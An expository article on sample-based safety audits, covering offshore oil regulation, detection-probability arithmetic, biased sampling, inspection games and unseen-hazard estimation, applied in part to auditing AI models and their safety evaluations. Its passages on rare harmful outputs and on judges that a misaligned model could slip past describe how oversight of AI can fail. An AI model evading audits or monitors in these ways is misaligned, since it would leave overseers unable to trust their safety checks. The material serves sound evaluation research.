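# Sample-based audits of deployed systems as a way of verifying safety claims

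## What a sample-based audit is and the ways it can miss a hazard

A sample-based audit checks some of an organisation's deployed systems against written requirements, as a basis for conclusions about all of them. Companies and regulators rely on such audits in oil production, chemicals, railways and defence, where nobody has time to inspect every platform or read every maintenance record. AI developers are coming under similar arrangements, in which an outside party examines part of what the developer has built or recorded and readers take the result as evidence about the rest. In all these fields, the auditor usually starts from the organisation's own account of what could go wrong, and can confirm every detail of that account without establishing whether it is complete.

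The operator is the organisation that runs or supplies the systems; for AI, this is usually the developer. A safety claim is a statement by the operator, definite enough to check, that some risk is absent, rare or controlled. "Every crane on our platforms has had its annual inspection" qualifies, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check. A self-assessment is the operator's own account of its compliance or risk. Independent verification means checking a claim with evidence that the operator neither chose nor produced. Most audits meet this strict standard only in part. An unmodelled hazard is a way of causing harm that the operator's risk analysis does not include.

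The audit criteria are the written requirements against which the auditor compares each item, and the sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the items. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in terms of the criteria. The January 2025 draft of its standard ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and establishing how far the organisation fulfils the criteria. An audit under this definition therefore reaches no conclusion about anything the criteria leave out. The final edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026, and the main changes ISO lists concern remote auditing.

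### One audit from start to finish

The American rule for offshore oil and gas shows the whole sequence. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, the US government required every offshore operator to run a safety and environmental management system, a documented set of procedures that now has seventeen elements, and to have it audited. The regulator is the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the rule as it stood in August 2026 under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*.

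The operator assesses itself first. It writes a hazards analysis for each facility, which must cover the hazards of the operation, previous incidents, the control technology and the likely effects if that technology fails. It also writes a shorter, step-by-step analysis for individual jobs. The people who carry out the facility analysis must know both the operation and the method, but nobody from outside has to take part. In *The Process Safety Audit*, Allford (2014) reported a survey of members of the European Process Safety Centre, all large multinationals. They regarded continuous self-assessment by the site as the foundation of auditing and doubted that an independent audit would achieve much in the long term without it.

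The operator helps set the scope of the audit. Every three years it hires an accredited audit firm and, at least 30 days before the audit, sends the regulator a plan listing the facilities it proposes to include. The regulator may change the list. The leader of the audit team must have no affiliation with the operator, although the other members may come from the operator's staff. The original 2010 rule was less strict and let an operator use its own qualified employees for the entire audit, according to the National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs*. Organisations outside the oil industry also influence the scope of their audits. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Audit Manual* (2026), which follows ISO 19011, the organisation under audit arranges the programme of visits and interviews, and its staff normally escort the auditors. The escorts are a sensible way to keep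 auditors safe and save them time, but they also mean that auditors see the site in the company of the people they are auditing.

The auditor then draws the sample. BSEE (2024), which analyzed 50 audits from the round that ran from late 2020 into 2023, puts the required share at 15% of each operator's facilities. The only percentage in the text of the audit section itself is 100%, for exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

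ISO describes two ways to choose an audit sample. In judgement-based sampling, the audit team uses its competence and experience to pick items. It may consider earlier audits, the complexity of the processes, recent changes in technology, and significant risks already identified. ISO acknowledges that auditors using this method cannot statistically estimate the uncertainty of their conclusions. In statistical sampling, the auditor selects items using probability theory and decides beforehand how much risk of a misleading sample to accept; a sampling risk of 5% corresponds to a confidence level of 95%. Each item may give a pass or a fail, as when the auditor checks completed forms against a procedure, or a value on a continuous scale.

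An experienced auditor's choice of what to inspect may well find more problems than a random sample, but it is a worse basis for generalising. A team that goes where the known risks are will also learn most about hazards that have already been identified. The offshore sample appears to have been chosen by judgement. By early 2023 auditors had visited about 84% of production facilities in water deeper than 200 metres, but only 32% of the structures without permanent staff. That is defensible, since the deepwater platforms produce over 90% of the oil and carry much of the risk, but it is still selection bias, because the facilities that auditors visited differ systematically from the ones they did not.

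At the facility, the auditors interview people, watch work and compare what they see with the operator's procedures. If the facility has no staff, they may combine a visit with photographs, documents and interviews with the maintenance crew, so some of the evidence comes from the operator. The auditors write up good practices, deficiencies and "opportunities for improvement". The operator sends the regulator this report and a plan for correcting the deficiencies within 60 days of the audit's end.

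Last, someone generalises from the sample to the whole operation. This may be the operator's board, the regulator or a member of the public, and they may not have seen the facilities. ISO describes the purpose of sampling as forming a conclusion about the whole population, and warns that a full examination might have led to a different conclusion. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis*, which covers the audits of 2017 to 2020, similarly cautions that the deficiencies in safe work practices came from the facilities auditors had visited, so they could reflect a local lapse or a company-wide one. The same must hold for good results, since a well-kept platform may belong to a careless company.

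### Four ways to miss a fault

An audit can miss a fault because the faulty item was never on the sampling frame. In ISO's sequence of steps, the auditor defines the extent and composition of the population before choosing a method or a sample size, so an omission at that stage affects every later step. The offshore rule covers well abandonment, wireline work, coiled tubing and other well operations done without a drilling rig, yet BSEE found that audit firms rarely included them in the scope. Such work was growing at the time. Operators reported 13.9 million worker hours in construction for 2022, more than in any of the previous six years, and the dismantling of old installations contributes heavily to that category.

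Audit coverage is little better for drilling rigs. Of the 48 rigs active in early 2023, 24 had never been audited under the rule. Many rigs work in American waters on short contracts, leave and return later. Operators also argue for leaving a rig out of the audit plan, either because it has just arrived and has few records or because it is about to leave. BSEE was not sure that the regulation would let it insist on including these rigs.

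Sometimes a hazardous item is on the sampling frame, but the auditor does not draw it. Suppose an operator has forty platforms, one of which has a dangerous fault, and the auditor picks six at random. The chance that the sample includes the faulty platform is 15%. If the auditor picks twelve, the chance is 30%, and only picking all forty guarantees that it is included.

In other cases the auditor samples and checks the faulty item, but the criteria include no test for the fault. During the 2017–2020 round, BSEE noted that some operators' programmes for keeping equipment sound did not seem to cover every high-risk concern, such as general corrosion of the facility. An auditor who asked only whether the operator had done the inspections in its programme could have passed a corroding platform. Criteria can also be out of date. The 2020–2023 audits had to follow the 2004 third edition of the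 industry's recommended practice, although a fourth edition had appeared in 2019. BSEE (2025) still listed the move to the fourth edition, which adds material on risk management, as a proposal.

Finally, the auditor may find the fault and not report it, or report it in a form that leads to no action. BSEE recorded that the first audits, from 2012 to 2014, showed strict adherence to an industry checklist and "fear of reporting details and receiving INCs", the formal notices of noncompliance that the regulator can issue. This is a short remark in a table, without a count of what went unreported, which would be hard to get. A milder problem is that an auditor may label a fault an "opportunity for improvement" when it is a deficiency, and only a deficiency obliges the operator to submit a correction plan. BSEE thought that some items with this label in later reports read much like deficiencies.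 The audit firms answered that they agree on the label as a team and take care not to use it for a systemic problem.

A larger sample helps only when the faulty item is on the sampling frame but was not drawn. In the example of the forty platforms, an auditor who visits all forty still has no chance of finding a fault on a workover vessel that nobody listed. More visits also do not help if the audit criteria omit the fault, or if the auditor finds it but leaves it out of the report. The Arctic requirement to audit every facility therefore removes only the risk that a faulty facility on the list is not drawn.

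A check can sometimes miss a fault even when its criteria cover that fault. The probability that it reveals a fault in an item that has one is called its test sensitivity. If several platforms share the fault, more visits give an imperfect check more chances to find it. This works only if the sensitivity is above zero, and for a fault that no one has thought of, it may be zero or close to it.

The other failures therefore need different remedies. BSEE proposed to recommend that each audit include every type of facility and operation, which would fix the sampling frame without necessarily adding visits. If the audit criteria miss a hazard, someone has to rewrite them. Reporting depends on who pays the auditor, who sees the report first and what happens after a bad report.

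### Checking conformity and searching for hazards

The trouble with criteria comes from a difference between two activities that are both called auditing. An auditor can check whether the operator meets the requirements, or search for anything that could cause harm, whether or not a requirement covers it. A conformity check is finished once the auditor has compared every sampled item with every criterion, but a search for hazards has no definite end, which is one reason audit contracts tend to be for conformity checks.

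The offshore rule grew out of this distinction. According to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*, the Marine Board of the National Research Council found in 1990 that prescriptive regulation had pushed the industry into a "compliance mentality", which did not help it to identify all the risks of its operations. Management systems were meant to fix this by making operators look for hazards themselves. But an audit of such a system can itself become a check of conformity, now with documents the operator wrote. The rule requires the operator's programme to identify and manage hazards, but it defines the goal as ensuring that everyone aboard is "complying with the policies and procedures identified in your SEMS". In 2024, after four rounds of audits, BSEE judged that the existing requirements focused on documentation and did too little to combine the systems' elements into one approach to risk.

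Guidance in other industries is similar. NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, advises auditors of railway organisations to base each question on a documented requirement of the system, and to prepare by reading the organisation's safety case (its written argument that it operates safely) and its hazard registers. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel examined the company's US refineries. Allford quotes the panel's concern that the audits had concentrated on compliance and on whether the legally required systems were in place. BP did not appear to have used the audits to ensure that those systems delivered the safety performance it wanted.

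Some guidance encourages auditors to look beyond their original plan. NZTA tells them to follow natural leads and not to treat the audit as a box-ticking exercise. The UK Ministry of Defence lets auditors widen the original scope when a trail of evidence, or "audit thread", leads outside it, and expects them to deal with any new risks they find. In the offshore audits of 2020–2023, auditors caught hazards that operators' job analyses had omitted: dropped objects, falls from height and bad weather. The rule requires a job analysis to identify the hazards of each step, so an omission is a breach, but the auditor has to recognise it. These three hazards are among the most familiar in the industry, and any experienced auditor would have had them in mind before boarding. The audits are therefore decent evidence that outsiders can spot a known hazard missing from a particular job analysis, but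 much weaker evidence that they can spot one missing from job analyses across the industry.

For that harder case, ISO mostly offers a check on the process. The auditor should give assurance that the organisation's way of identifying risks is credible, looking at the inputs it used and how it evaluated them. A good process makes omissions less likely, but an auditor can approve the process without looking for risks it missed.

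### What the sampled item is in AI

In offshore audits, the sampled item is a platform, a rig or a completed form. In AI audits, it could be one of several things, and the choice determines the sampling frame and therefore which hazards can fall outside it.

The item may be a model version, meaning one particular trained model with its settings. The frame is then the operator's list of versions, which may omit a version that runs only inside the company or a change of instructions that nobody counted as a new version. The item may also be a conversation between a user and a chatbot, drawn from the operator's logs, in which case auditors cannot sample conversations that the operator did not keep. Or it may be the entire sequence of steps in a run by an AI agent, a model that works through a task by using software tools. The criteria for agent runs need particular thought because each step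 can look harmless when the run as a whole is not, and each run can look harmless when the combined work of several agents is not.

The sampled item may also be one of the developer's own safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave or whether its safeguards hold. An outside party picks some of these evaluations, repeats them or examines how the developer carried them out, and compares the results with the developer's report. The sampling frame is then the list of tests the developer decided to run, which is close to a restatement of its risk analysis. An unmodelled hazard will usually have no test on that list. Someone who repeated every evaluation on the list would have good grounds for trusting the developer's reported results. To learn anything about the unmodelled hazard, they would still have to devise new tests and have enough access to the model to run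 them.

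## What a sample can prove, and how biased selection weakens it

Much of the arithmetic of searching for hidden faults comes from veterinary medicine, where officials test some animals to decide whether a disease is present in the rest of the herd. An auditor with a list of systems faces the same problem. Both want a high detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one case of a disease or fault that is present.

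### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a fraction p of an operator's systems have some fault, and that the auditor's check reveals it in a faulty system with probability s, the test sensitivity. If the auditor picks one system at random, the check turns up the fault with probability ps, because the system has to be faulty and the check has to work. It turns up nothing with probability 1 − ps. For n systems with independent results, the probability of finding nothing at all is (1 − ps)^n, so the detection probability is

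1 − (1 − ps)^n

AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance*, a reference sheet for animal-health surveys, has the same expression for a single herd or flock.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 systems, 20 of which have a dangerous fault, and an auditor checks 50 at random. If the check is perfect, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or 0.64, of finding the fault. If the check reveals the fault only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 0.45, so an honest audit of one system in twenty would be more likely than not to miss it.

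The formula is slightly off because it assumes that every draw is from the full fleet, whereas an auditor does not check the same system twice. With a perfect check, the auditor misses the fault only if all 50 systems come from the 980 sound ones. The probability of that is (980/1000) × (979/999) × … × (931/951), or 0.355, so the exact detection probability is about 0.65. For an imperfect check, Green (2025) gives the full calculation in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*. It multiplies the probability of drawing j faulty systems by the probability (1 − s)^j that the check misses all of them, then adds up the results for every possible j. In the example, the detection probability is 0.46.

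The correction makes little difference here because 50 is a small part of 1,000, but it matters in a small fleet. If one platform in forty is faulty, an auditor who checks all forty with a perfect test is certain to find it, yet the simple formula gives a probability of 0.64. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, complained that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and called these assumptions "virtually always invalid".

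Green's version also allows for false alarms. If uninfected animals sometimes test positive, the investigator may tolerate a few positives before concluding that the disease is present. Auditors do something similar when they treat a single bad result as a local lapse. If the auditor of the 1,000 systems has a perfect check but reports a problem only after finding two or more faulty systems, the detection probability falls from 0.65 to 0.26. APHIS, the US government's animal and plant health inspection service, likewise warns in its guidance that a testing protocol with almost no false positives will have lower sensitivity, and that the sample size has to allow for this.

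### When the operator supplies the list

These results hold only if the auditor draws the sample at random from the whole fleet. AusVet states that all its online calculators for such surveys assume the sampled units are representative of the population.

Suppose instead that the operator supplies the list. It leaves out 200 systems, perhaps because they are awaiting replacement or are hard to reach, and offers the 800 it maintains best, which include only four of the 20 faulty systems. The auditor picks 50 of the 800 at random and has a perfect check, but the detection probability is now 0.23. The auditor's working papers would look the same as before, because the sample size hasn't changed and the draw was properly random.

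| 50 systems checked, 20 of 1,000 faulty | Simple formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all 1,000, perfect check | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Random draw from all 1,000, sensitivity 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Draw from 800 well-kept systems (4 faulty), perfect check | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Draw from 800 well-kept systems (4 faulty), sensitivity 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Audit criteria do not cover the fault | 0 | 0 |

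The auditor would have to check about 180 of the 800 systems on the biased list to get back to a 0.65 chance of finding the fault. Access to the 200 missing systems would be much more useful. Sixteen of them are faulty, so ten random checks among them would find the fault with probability 0.57, well over twice the chance from 50 checks on the offered list.

Biased selection also distorts the estimate of how common the fault is. An auditor who checked all 800 systems on the list would find four faults and report a rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. The larger sample would only make the wrong figure look more reliable.

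How much the bias lowers the chance of detecting the fault depends on how strongly the fault is correlated with poor upkeep. If the two were unrelated, the 800 listed systems would contain about 16 of the faulty ones and the detection probability would stay at 0.65. The auditor cannot tell from the sample which of these situations applies, because the list omits the other 200 systems. The detection probability is the same whether the operator left those 200 out deliberately or lost track of them.

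In the last row of the table, s is zero, so 1 − (1 − s)^n is also zero, whether the auditor checks 50 systems or all 1,000.

### What a clean result rules out

An auditor who finds nothing wrong will usually want to know how common the fault could still be. The conventional answer is the fault rate p at which a sample of n would have had only a 5% chance of producing a clean result. With a perfect check, p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. The paper credited the formula to Hanley and gave it for samples of more than 30.

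After 50 clean checks, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 6%, or nearly 60 systems in a fleet of 1,000, which is three times as many faulty systems as the example contains. If the check has a sensitivity of 0.6, the bound rises to 3/(50 × 0.6), or 10%. Surveys for "disease freedom" in animals have the same limit. According to the documentation of epiR, a statistics package for epidemiologists, they can establish only that a disease is rarer than some level chosen in advance. Demonstrating true freedom would require examining every animal with a perfect test.

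To conclude from the 6% bound that the fault rate is 95% likely to be lower, an auditor needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each fault rate was before the audit. Several priors are meant to be neutral, but they give different bounds. After 50 clean checks, treating all fault rates as equally plausible gives about 6%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends putting the available information into the prior openly, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". Cautious bounds also affect later calculations. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several of them gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. Using the available information has a drawback in a safety audit, however, because much of it may come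 from the operator's self-assessment, which contains nothing about hazards the operator did not model.

The rule of three also gives the sample size needed to detect a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials. With 10,000 trials, the chance is only 63%. If the check catches 60% of the failures, the tester needs 50,000 trials for the same 95% chance.

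Some industries demand even more than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how anyone could show that critical software is as reliable as required. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that some safety-critical systems had prompted the work because their failure probability had to be below one in a billion per hour, or per cycle of operation. To support the hourly figure by the rule of three, a tester would have to observe three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. The 1993 paper noted that such requirements often lie at or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them.

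A different calculation leads to the same difficulty. If every failure rate is equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of a further x hours without one is t/(t + x). After one year without a failure, a system has an even chance of completing a second year without one, and one chance in eleven of completing ten more. A stronger claim needs support from something besides the test record, such as knowledge of how the system works, which means relying again on the operator's own analysis. Engineering standards have not resolved this. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

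### Checks that are not independent

The figure of 30,000 trials depends on each trial providing new information. But faults often cluster, because systems at one site share a maintenance crew or a configuration.

Suppose the 1,000 systems sit at 50 sites with 20 systems each, and all 20 faulty systems are at one site. An auditor who draws 50 systems at random from the full list still has a 0.65 chance of finding the fault. If the auditor picks five sites at random to save on travel and checks ten systems at each, the chance drops to 0.10, the probability that the bad site is among the five. After the first check at a site, the other nine add nothing, so the 50 checks have an effective sample size of five. Checking one system at each of the 50 sites would be certain to find the fault.

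Clustering is seldom this extreme. When estimating a fault rate, survey statisticians commonly divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items checked in each cluster and r measures how alike those items are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical. With ten checks per site and r at 1, the 50 checks count as five. With r at 0.2, they count as about 18. This correction is only a rough guide to detection. AusVet's sheet instead calculates the chance of detecting the disease within an infected herd, then combines the results across herds.

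The auditor's mistakes may be related too. A sensitivity of 0.6 could mean that the check has an independent 60% chance of detecting the fault in each faulty system. Checking the whole fleet would then almost certainly expose the fault, because the auditor would have 20 chances to notice it. But it could also mean that the check always detects 60% of the kinds of fault that occur and never detects the rest. In that case the detection probability cannot exceed 0.6, however many systems the auditor checks. Green replaces the fixed sensitivity with a range of possible values and warns that the usual sample sizes may not be conservative enough. For veterinary tests, that range can be estimated from their track record against known infections, but nobody has collected such a record for most audit checks.

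For AI models, the answers to a single prompt are an obvious cluster. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. A change of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the most dangerous rewrite. Thirty thousand answers to the original wording would almost certainly all have been harmless, and a tester who counted them as 30,000 independent trials of the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its safety.

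### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, so even very rare behaviour will occur. At two billion a day, users send 30,000 queries in just over a second. Before release, developers test with only hundreds or thousands. Several research groups have tried to make up for these small samples by extracting more information from each test.

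Auditors can learn from how a model's answers to the same query vary. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

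Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. The researchers reduced the number needed by using importance sampling, in which a tester samples from a distorted source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the distortion. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely to produce an answer, that answer counts for one-thousandth. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

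There is little direct confirmation below that level, because the brute-force figures used for comparison came from 10,000 samples. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack, and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour the judges miss. As with an insensitive test in an ordinary audit, a judge that never recognises some kind of harm will lead to an estimate of zero for it.

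Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied variation between queries. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of queries. Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of p shrinks towards zero by about the same factor.

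Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The tester can forecast these probabilities without having seen a query that dangerous. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The method is based on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples and supports this shape under fairly general conditions.

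The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes and models, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler statistical model had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while the new method underestimated it 34% of the time. For most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also went fairly well.

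A factor of 50 is tolerable for deciding which of several risks deserves attention before release, but it is a weak basis for claiming that some behaviour will occur less than once in a million queries. The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that adversaries may adapt and that users may take a model into new settings. In the earlier example, using the method to extrapolate from 50 systems to 1,000 assumes that the 50 came from the full list. If they came from the well-kept 800, the extrapolation will have the same bias as the sample.

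Angell and colleagues used similar theory to accurately predict the worst case among unseen queries. But they split the rewritten requests into two sets at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both. Their result shows that forecasts can stay accurate when the wording is new, but new subject matter would be a harder test.

The most recent method constructs its own distribution of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers through a fixed mathematical mapping, so that every prompt has a definite probability. They then work towards severe behaviour in stages, each time keeping the fraction of prompts with the worst responses and generating new prompts near those. If each stage keeps a tenth, reaching the target severity after four stages implies a probability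 of about one in 10,000. The method needs only prompts and responses, and as few as 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues state that the resulting probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment. They needed an artificial distribution because direct sampling from realistic conversations, including OpenAI's simulation of deployment, becomes too imprecise when the behaviour is rare. They measured two behaviours that come in degrees, excessively long output and repetition. A staged search needs such a scale to identify which responses are closer to the target, and many hazards have no obvious one.

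All these methods require someone to define the unwanted behaviour before the calculation starts. They can make it much easier to show that a listed behaviour is rare, but estimating how much unwanted behaviour is missing from the list requires different statistical methods.

### Selection as a game

An operator that knows about a fault may change its behaviour because an audit is coming. Mathematicians have studied this since the 1960s through inspection games, which began with work on arms control. In these games, an inspector with limited resources decides what to inspect, the inspected party decides whether to break the rules, and each anticipates the other's likely choice.

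*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control and accident prevention, where no adversary acts strategically. In safety audits, the games apply to faults the operator knows about or suspects, because an operator cannot deliberately conceal a hazard it has not thought of. They also have some bearing on unknown faults, since an operator that habitually steers auditors away from untidy sites will hide any unknown faults there too.

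*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple model of deterrence. Let b be the operator's penalty if the inspector catches a violation, and d its gain if the violation goes unnoticed. With detection probability P, breaking the rules brings an average return of d(1 − P) − bP. The operator does better to comply when this is negative, that is, when P is greater than d/(b + d). In the example of the 1,000 systems, a random draw with a perfect check has a detection probability of 0.65, enough to deter an operator whose gain is less than about 1.8 times the penalty. If the operator picks the 800 systems, the detection probability falls to 0.23, which deters it only if the gain is below 0.3 times the penalty. Operator control over the list thus reduces the largest gain that the same penalty can deter to about a sixth.

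Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport shows how a sample can become biased when passengers spot the inspectors first. In Avenhaus's model, the best proportion of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, since at that rate dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. The city's actual figures came close to this, and in theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them, so the checks were not truly random.

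Advance notice of a safety audit can have a more drastic effect. Suppose the auditor draws 50 of the 1,000 systems at random but tells the operator which ones a month ahead. The operator can examine those 50 and repair any faulty ones. On average it will find one. After that repair the audit cannot detect the fault, and 19 faulty systems remain in use. Some faults take longer than a month to repair, so the effect will often be smaller, but paperwork and housekeeping are easy to improve in that time.

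Announcing the method of selection, however, can help the inspector. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe this as leadership, where the inspector publicly commits to a strategy and the other side responds to it. For instance, the inspector might commit to drawing 50 systems by lot on the morning of the visit. In the model of *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to the right random strategy, the inspected party obeys the rules until the inspections run out, when the deterrent disappears. An operator that has just finished a three-yearly audit is in much the same position, unless the regulator can also visit unannounced.

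Games of this kind also help an auditor choose between random and risk-targeted samples. In the earlier fleet, 200 systems are poorly kept, 16 of them faulty, and 800 are well kept. If the auditor knows which are which and takes all 50 checks from the 200, perfect checks will find a fault with probability 0.99. Targeting is clearly better here than sampling the whole fleet at random. But if the operator knows about the targeting and can choose where to cut corners, it will do so among the 800, where the auditor never looks. If the operator gains equally from cutting corners anywhere, the auditor's best defence is to check the same proportion of each group, ten of the 200 and 40 of the 800. The detection probability is then about 0.65 wherever the 20 faults are. Avenhaus reports from work on arms control that if violations are more profitable in one group, the inspector should put more effort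 there, and that violations will also concentrate there.

With an unmodelled hazard, nobody has deliberately placed the faults, but the auditor may still be wrong about where the risk lies. For example, an operator might install a faulty software update first on its best-kept systems, and an auditor who checks only the 200 poorly kept ones would miss it. If the auditor reserved ten of the 50 checks for a random draw from the whole fleet, the chance of finding the fault would rise from zero to about 0.18, provided the check can recognise it. If the auditor was right about the risk, the same precaution would lower the detection probability only from 0.99 to 0.98.

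## Estimating the hazards that nobody has listed

An auditor who records everything that goes wrong, instead of working through a checklist, may find hazards that nobody had listed. The way these discoveries accumulate also gives some idea of how many hazards remain undiscovered. Ecologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because a survey of rainforest insects always misses some species and they want to know how many.

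### The chance that the next incident is new

Suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 incident reports by type and finds 12 types that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of reports. Here that is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because a report picked at random from the pile has no match among the other 999 only if it is one of the 12. So 1.2% of the reports would have been new if they had arrived last, and the next report should be new about as often. The same result follows from algebra. A type that makes up a fraction p of all incidents appears exactly once in n reports with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the type is missing from n − 1 reports and then turns up in the next one. Summing over all types gives the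 chance of something new, which the auditor can estimate without knowing how many types exist or how common they are.

At 1.2%, the auditor can expect to wait about 83 incidents for a new type, and has a 70% chance of seeing at least one in the next 100. These figures are rough, since another 1,000 reports from the same operation could easily have contained eight or sixteen one-off types.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen types by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 12 types appear once in the 1,000 reports and six appear twice, the estimate is 12²/(2 × 6), or 12 unseen types. Together they account for the 1.2% of incidents, so each makes up about 0.1% on average. The estimate is a lower bound, because much rarer types are unlikely to appear in a sample of this size.

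### Unseen paths in software and unseen situations on the road

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on enormous numbers of random inputs to find crashes. He treated each input as a captured animal and each path through the program's code as a species. In one test of a widely used image library, 447 paths had occurred exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance was below one in a million.

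The fuzzer had found no crashes. A first crash would count as a new species, so the Good–Turing figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents this as a way to assess the risk that remains after a clean test. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much tighter bound for crashes alone, about one in 40 million. The Good–Turing figure covers every kind of behaviour the test has not yet produced, some of which could be harmful in ways a crash detector cannot recognise.

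Counting the unseen paths proved harder. Böhme's figures imply a Chao1 estimate of about 6,400 paths in total after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low. The second estimate implied that the fuzzer had covered 98% of the paths within a day, while the week's results imply about 94%. That is still close enough to help a tester decide when to stop. Böhme fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimators reasonably accurate. They are difficult to check in general because nobody can work out from a real program's code exactly which parts are reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) was still proposing ways to test them seven years later, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares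 newer estimators with Good–Turing for bias and average error.

The fuzzer also violated an assumption of the method, because it built new inputs from old ones that had produced interesting results. Ten minutes into a run, the extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Human auditors also follow leads, and one find can take them to an area that their earlier observations gave no hint of.

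A more basic limitation is that Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, an estimate based on incident reports covers only hazards that could lead to a reported incident. If an operator's staff never report a certain kind of near miss, it will not be among the 12 one-off types or the estimated 12 unseen ones.

Developers of automated vehicles worry about situations on the road that they have not yet listed. They use a method called SOTIF (safety of the intended function) for cases where a car behaves dangerously although no part has failed. They look for events that trigger such behaviour, fix each problem they find and add the situation to a catalogue. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that this may never give enough confidence if the triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes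 from a huge number of very rare events.

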